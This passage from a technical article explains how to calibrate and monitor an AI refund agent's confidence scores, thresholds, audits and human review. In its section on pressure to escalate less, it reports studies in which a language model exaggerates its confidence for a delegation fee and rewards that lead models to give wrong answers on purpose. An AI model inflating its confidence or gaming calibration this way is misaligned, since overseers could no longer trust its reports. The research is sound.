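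| Escalation during the task | Labelled runs with a signal from every step | Runs are expensive and failures show early | Recalculate the thresholds |
| Agent decides | None, but enough labelled cases to test its choices | There is no usable score, or costs come as text | Change the prompt and test again |

These policies can still use a simple threshold on one number. For learning to defer, that number is the reviewer's estimated accuracy minus the agent's, and a case goes to review when the difference exceeds $r/L$. A separate label can record the reason for the uncertainty, so the reviewer knows whether to look for missing evidence or a gap in the policy.

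For the refund shop, the most promising addition is a measure of staff accuracy by type of case, because a single threshold can be worse than none when reviewers do poorly on some types. The agent's runs are probably too short for escalation partway through to save much, and since the shop already has a score, it has little reason to let the agent choose its own threshold.

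## Keeping the correction and the threshold valid in use

The refund agent's calibrator records how often the agent was right in 1,000 past cases. It keeps converting a stated confidence of 0.95 to 0.84 even if the agent is no longer right 84% of the time in such cases, so the shop has to check the agent's accuracy itself.

### A fall in accuracy that leaves coverage unchanged

Suppose the shop changes its refund policy and the agent misreads the new one. Its accuracy falls by ten percentage points at every confidence level, but its stated confidence, the calibrator and the threshold of 0.80 stay the same.

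| Stated confidence | Calibrated score | Cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 300 | 92% | 82% | 24 | 54 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 300 | 84% | 74% | 48 | 78 |
| Agent acts | | 600 | 88% | 78% | 72 | 132 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 200 | 72% | 62% | 56 | 76 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 120 | 60% | 50% | 48 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 80 | 45% | 35% | 44 | 52 |
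| Staff review | | 400 | 63% | 53% | 148 | 188 |

The agent still acts on 600 cases, so coverage stays at 60%, but selective risk rises from 12% to 22%. At $50 per mistake and $10 per review, the total cost rises from $7,600 to $10,600, more than the $10,000 cost of having staff review every case.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes the rate at which agents abstain as an operational signal, because a high rate may reveal missing tools or unclear policies. This use is sensible, but the escalation rate depends only on what the agent states, so a dashboard that tracks only that rate would not show this fall in accuracy.

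A record of staff corrections would reveal this drop in accuracy, because the share of wrong answers among the escalated cases rises from 37% to 47%. But if accuracy had fallen only at confidence levels of 0.95 and 0.99, that share would have stayed at 37% even though selective risk would still have reached 22%.

### How different faults show

| Change | Effect on the calibrator | Where it shows |
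|---|---|---|
| New model version | The same case can get a different answer, a different confidence or both | The distribution of stated confidence, and accuracy when the new version answers old labelled cases |
| Changed prompt | The same | The same |
| New kind of case | Accuracy at each level moves towards the agent's accuracy on the new cases | The mix of case types, and audits of each type |
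| Changed base rate | Accuracy at each level may rise or fall with overall accuracy | Random audits; coverage may move only slightly |

The shop can test a new model or prompt before launch by running it on the labelled cases, for which staff have already established the correct decision and amount. It should do this even if the new version is better. Microsoft's document-reading service gives each extracted value a confidence score, and *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) reports that the service's latest release improved the score's AUROC by up to 14%. A customer who had tuned a threshold on the old scores would still need to recheck it.

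Even a small change, such as rewording the prompt, can affect accuracy. When Shen did this with three small models, their accuracy changed by up to four percentage points, although all three remained overconfident. A drop of that size could matter for the refund agent, whose answers at 0.95 are only four points above the threshold.

A change in the base rate can be harmless. If a larger share of messages is difficult and the agent states lower confidence on them, accuracy at each confidence level may stay the same. The calibrator is then still correct, and coverage falls as it should.

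The harmful case is one in which wrong answers become more common but have the same mix of stated confidences as before. If overall accuracy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the odds of being right change by the same factor at every level:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If the refund agent's accuracy fell from 78% to 68% in this way, the factor would be 0.60. A calibrated score of 0.84 should then become 0.76, which is below the threshold. Without the correction, selective risk would rise to 18.5%, while coverage would fall only from 60% to about 56%. The formula requires the new overall accuracy, which the shop usually has to estimate from a random sample of labelled cases.

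### Thresholds reused on another task

The table gives the full results of Shen's transfer test, which applied five models' thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA. The last two columns show how many percentage points the TruthfulQA error rate was above the 20% limit, first with raw scores and then with a temperature fitted for each benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy, science | Accuracy, misconceptions | Excess, raw | Excess, calibrated |
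|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 78.5% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 69.2% | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 67.1% | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 50.7% | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 30.6 | Accepts nothing |

All five models exceeded the limit before recalibration, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. The first three answered more than 80% of the science questions correctly, so they could probably meet the limit there while accepting almost every answer. On TruthfulQA, their raw thresholds accepted more than 99% of the answers, so their error rates were close to those with no threshold.

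After recalibration, only Gemma 3 12B came close to the limit while still answering questions. Recalibration couldn't help Llama, whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Moving from science to questions designed to mislead is a harsher change than most teams will face, so these results don't predict how large the failures would be for refunds.

### Predictors moved to another agent

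A change of agent can be less damaging on average but still cause a large error for one agent. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) studied a separate predictor that monitors a coding agent and ends the run once the predictor's confidence in success or failure reaches 95%. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten models on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, training and calibrating the predictor on nine models and then applying it to the tenth.

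Over all ten models, the predictor's confidence in success was only 0.019 too high on average, but this average concealed a much larger error for GPT-5-mini. When the predictor predicted success for GPT-5-mini, its confidence averaged 0.97, and only 78% of those runs succeeded.

Cao then trained predictors on eight models and applied each to the remaining two, so that differences between the two couldn't come from differently trained predictors. After a correction for each model's base rate, the errors for the two models typically differed by 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure. Both differences were below 0.05, the level Cao had set in advance as a sign of a broad problem. But errors of 0.138 for GPT-5-mini's predicted successes and 0.111 for Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures persisted whichever other models were in the training data.

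The base-rate correction used the true outcomes of the new model's runs, which a team wouldn't have at launch. It also looks more effective than it was, because nearly all of the drop in average error for predicted failures, from 0.106 to 0.042, came from Gemini 3 Pro. That model's test runs all succeeded, so all 25 predictions of failure were wrong.

The two persistent errors did not clearly reappear on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor's confidence there was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5-mini, and the 45 predicted failures for Claude were too few to show whether the error recurred. Cao advises checking each new agent directly before relying on an old threshold, which is reasonable even though the study found no general failure.

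### Calibrating without new labels

Checking a new task requires labels, and several methods try to do without them. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) trained a small network called Thermometer on many labelled tasks to predict the best temperature for a new task from its unlabelled questions. On 57 exam subjects, each left out of training in turn, it reduced the average ECE of Llama 2 Chat 7B from 0.260 to 0.078. A single temperature fitted on the other subjects gave 0.119, and temperatures fitted with each subject's own labels gave 0.062. Ordinary temperature scaling did better than Thermometer once it had about 30 labelled questions, so a shop that can label 30 refunds has little need for Thermometer.

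Later methods use the base model, the version before fine-tuning into an assistant. *BaseCal* (2026) found that base models were better calibrated than their fine-tuned versions on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. DACA fits the assistant's temperature so that its probabilities resemble the base model's, using only questions on which the two models choose the same answer. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) introduced a method that improved on DACA. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.108 uncorrected, 0.078 with DACA and 0.029 with the new method. The gain was much smaller for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 0.113 to 0.092.

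Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SupportCal* that DACA discards a lot of data because the two versions of a model often disagree. Their method keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight if the base model and other pretrained models assign the assistant's answer a low probability. On medical exam questions, it reduced the average ECE of 12 models to 0.051, compared with 0.067 for DACA. These methods need the probabilities of the answer options and access to the base model, so a shop that rents its agent can't use them.

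Other methods adapt the model while it is in use. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) retrain a small model when its inputs shift, using its own judgements of its answers instead of labels, and report that the ECE fell by 56% to 78% on four models. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples several answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. On a new set of questions, this reduced the ECE of a Qwen3-8B model from 0.730 to 0.290, but the model's confidence was still far too inaccurate to use with a threshold of 0.80.

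All of these methods infer accuracy from how models behave, so they can't detect a mistake that the models make consistently. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the agent's instructions, the agent and its base model may agree on every wrong answer. Label-free calibration is a useful starting point when no labels exist, but it can't show that an agent is still accurate.

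### Errors above the threshold

In normal operation, the shop gets labels only for the 400 lowest-scoring cases, which staff review, while the mistakes that cost it money are among the other 600. AI developers face the same gap when they monitor their own systems. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Reviewing flagged transcripts can show how often a flag was justified, but not how much the monitors missed.

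The remedy is to audit a random sample of the accepted cases. Suppose the shop wants to notice if selective risk rises from 12% to 22%. It audits 120 accepted cases and raises an alarm if at least 21 are wrong. If the true rate is still 12%, this happens about 5% of the time, and if it has risen to 22%, about 90% of the time. For other rates, the approximate sample size is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2,$$

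where $p_0$ is the normal error rate and $p_1$ the rate that the shop wants to detect. A rise from 12% to 17% takes about 410 audits.

With 100 messages a day, the agent acts on 60. Auditing 10% of those takes 20 days to reach 120 cases, and in that time a ten-point rise in the error rate would cause about 120 extra mistakes, or $6,000 in losses. Auditing 20% halves the delay and the loss. If staff do the extra audits before the shop pays, the losses they prevent offset some or all of their cost. A $10 audit prevents an expected loss of $6 at a 12% error rate and $11 at 22%. With an alarm threshold this strict, the shop should expect about one false alarm a year if it runs the test every 20 days.

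#### Reweighting the audited cases

If staff label all 400 escalated cases and 60 of the 600 accepted ones, the labelled set contains too many difficult cases, and the agent would appear to be right about 66% of the time instead of 78%. The shop can correct this by weighting each labelled case by one divided by its probability of being labelled, so each labelled accepted case counts ten times and each escalated case once.

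The weights can also change the calibrator. For the refund agent, temperature scaling gives a temperature of 1.96 with the weights and about 2.3 without them. The unweighted version turns a stated confidence of 0.95 into 0.78 instead of 0.82, so 300 cases drop below the threshold and coverage falls from 60% to 30%. Platt scaling fits all five levels well, so omitting the weights changes its scores by less than one percentage point. The weights don't affect isotonic regression as long as each level keeps its own value, because every case at a given level had the same chance of being labeled.

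#### A threshold that adjusts itself

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random audits to adjust the threshold after every case. Their target $\alpha$ is the share of the agent's errors that nobody reviews. For the refund agent, this is 72 of 220, or 33%, when it has no audits. Cases below the threshold always go to an auditor, and cases above it go with a small probability $\gamma$. If an audited case is wrong, the threshold changes by

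$$\eta\,\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that this case had of an audit and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Right answers leave the threshold where it is. With $\alpha = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 0.10$, a mistake found by a random audit raises the threshold by $7\eta$, and a mistake among the escalated cases lowers it by $0.2\eta$. The first change is much larger because each mistake found by a random audit stands for about ten above the threshold.

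The method needs no assumptions about the data or the quality of the scores. The share of errors that escape review differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)$ divided by the expected number of errors. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.10$, this limit falls to three percentage points at 1,000 expected errors, which corresponds to about 4,500 refunds at the agent's usual error rate.

Gibbs and colleagues also refit the calibrator as they go, using weighted labels, which saved further reviews in most of their tests without affecting the guarantee. However, they assume that the auditor is always right, and their threshold is based on an error target rather than the shop's costs.

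### Pressure to escalate less

Escalations cost money, so a shop may favor the agent version with the lowest escalation rate, even if its answers are no better. Suppose a new version gives the same answers as the old one but states 0.95 wherever the old one stated 0.90. With the old calibrator and threshold, escalations fall from 400 to 200, but errors among the accepted cases rise from 72 to 128.

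Refitting the calibrator only partly fixes the problem. The answers in the 500 cases scored 0.95 are now right 79.2% of the time, just below the threshold, so the agent acts only on the 300 cases scored 0.99. The total cost is $8,200, compared with $7,600 for the old version, because the new scores don't separate two groups of cases that the old scores did.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this incentive with an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, even if the agent fails. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round game. If the user trusts every report, a failure after a confident report looks like bad luck, so the agent can exaggerate without losing its reputation.

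Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentive made its confidence less calibrated and less informative. They calculate that this way of reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from missing information that even a user who understands the agent's incentives can't recover.

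This is good evidence that a model can inflate its confidence when given an incentive to, but the incentive came from the experimental setup rather than from training. Evidence from training is less direct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers makes models excessively confident in wrong ones. None of these experiments trained an agent to escalate less and then measured its confidence, so it is plausible but unproven that such training would inflate confidence.

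Choosing a model by how rarely it escalates can cause trouble even without any training. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were similar in accuracy but had very different implicit thresholds, so choosing the one that escalates least would mostly mean choosing the one that acts most readily on doubtful answers.

A better reward also penalizes mistakes. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a proper scoring rule to the reward for correct answers, which improved calibration with little effect on accuracy. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some combined rewards lead a model to deliberately give wrong answers with low confidence, because doing so makes it well calibrated. The improvement in calibration may also be limited to familiar tasks, since the Qwen3-8B model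 with an ECE of 0.730 on new questions had already gone through Damani and colleagues' training.

### Reviewers who approve what they are sent

Escalation helps only if the reviewer catches the mistake. If the shop's staff caught half of the 148 wrong answers among the escalated cases, the other 74 would cost $3,700. The total would be $11,300, more than the $11,000 cost of letting the agent handle everything alone.

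Careless reviews also corrupt the next calibrator. When the agent states a confidence of 0.90, it is right 72% of the time, but staff who approve half of its mistakes would label 86% of the answers right. At 0.80, they would label 80% right when only 60% are. A calibrator fitted on these labels would put both levels at or above the threshold. The agent would then act on 920 cases instead of 600, and staff would no longer see most of the cases they now review.

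Some recent measurements suggest this worry is realistic. In the experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants without a special incentive accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the problem themselves in 48.5% of cases where people and the AI were equally good at it. Bonuses for independent work reduced this, but some participants gamed a flat bonus that did not depend on the AI's confidence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) measured how noisy a single review is in content moderation. A majority vote of three trained reviewers scored 2.7 to 3.4 percentage points higher than one reviewer on F1, which combines precision and recall.

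Escalating more cases can make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves hundreds of routine actions and then misses the harmful one, and shows that safety can peak at an escalation rate well below 100%. The kind of case escalated also matters. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) compared escalated customer chats with similar chats that people handled from the start. Chats took 9.5% longer when workers stepped in on their own initiative, but 40.8% longer when software escalated them because the customer was already frustrated. The experiment measured service quality, not the accuracy of decisions, but it suggests that a late handover limits what a person can put right.

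The refund shop can first compare the share of escalated answers that staff correct with the share its calibrator predicts are wrong. The calibrator predicts 37%, so if staff correct only 15%, either the agent has improved or staff are approving mistakes. To find out which, the shop can add cases with known errors to the queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. With 50 such cases, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, though reviewers may take a long time to approve an answer without checking it carefully.

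Labels for calibration should come from reviewers who decide before they see the agent's answer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes such a process for monitoring business agents, in which senior reviewers also check a sample of the first reviewers' labels. Labeling this way takes longer than approving a proposal, so the shop might reserve it for the random audits and a sample of the escalated cases.

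### A procedure for monitoring and refitting

The numbers here are for the refund shop and would differ elsewhere.

1. Before changing the model, the prompt or the agent's tools, run the new version on recent labelled cases that played no part in its design. Compare the accuracy and the number of cases at each confidence level with the old figures. If the vendor can change the model without notice, repeat a small fixed set of cases every week.
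2. Audit at least 10% of accepted cases at random, before payment where possible, and record the probability with which the software chose each one. Audit a larger share after a change or when a new kind of case appears.
3. After every 120 audits, raise an alarm if 21 or more answers were wrong. Compare the rate of staff corrections with the calibrator's prediction, and test reviewers with known errors a few times a year.
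4. After an alarm, send all cases of the affected type to staff. If the cause is unclear, send everything. This raises the shop's reviews from 40 to 100 a day, so customers may have to wait longer, which is better than having staff rush.
5. Label at least 200 to 300 fresh cases, fit Platt scaling with the weights described above, and recalculate the threshold if costs have changed. Release the calibrator and the threshold together.
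6. Let the agent act alone again once separate test cases support the new threshold. If the shop works to an error limit, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound should be within it. If no threshold passes, keep escalating until the agent or its confidence score improves.
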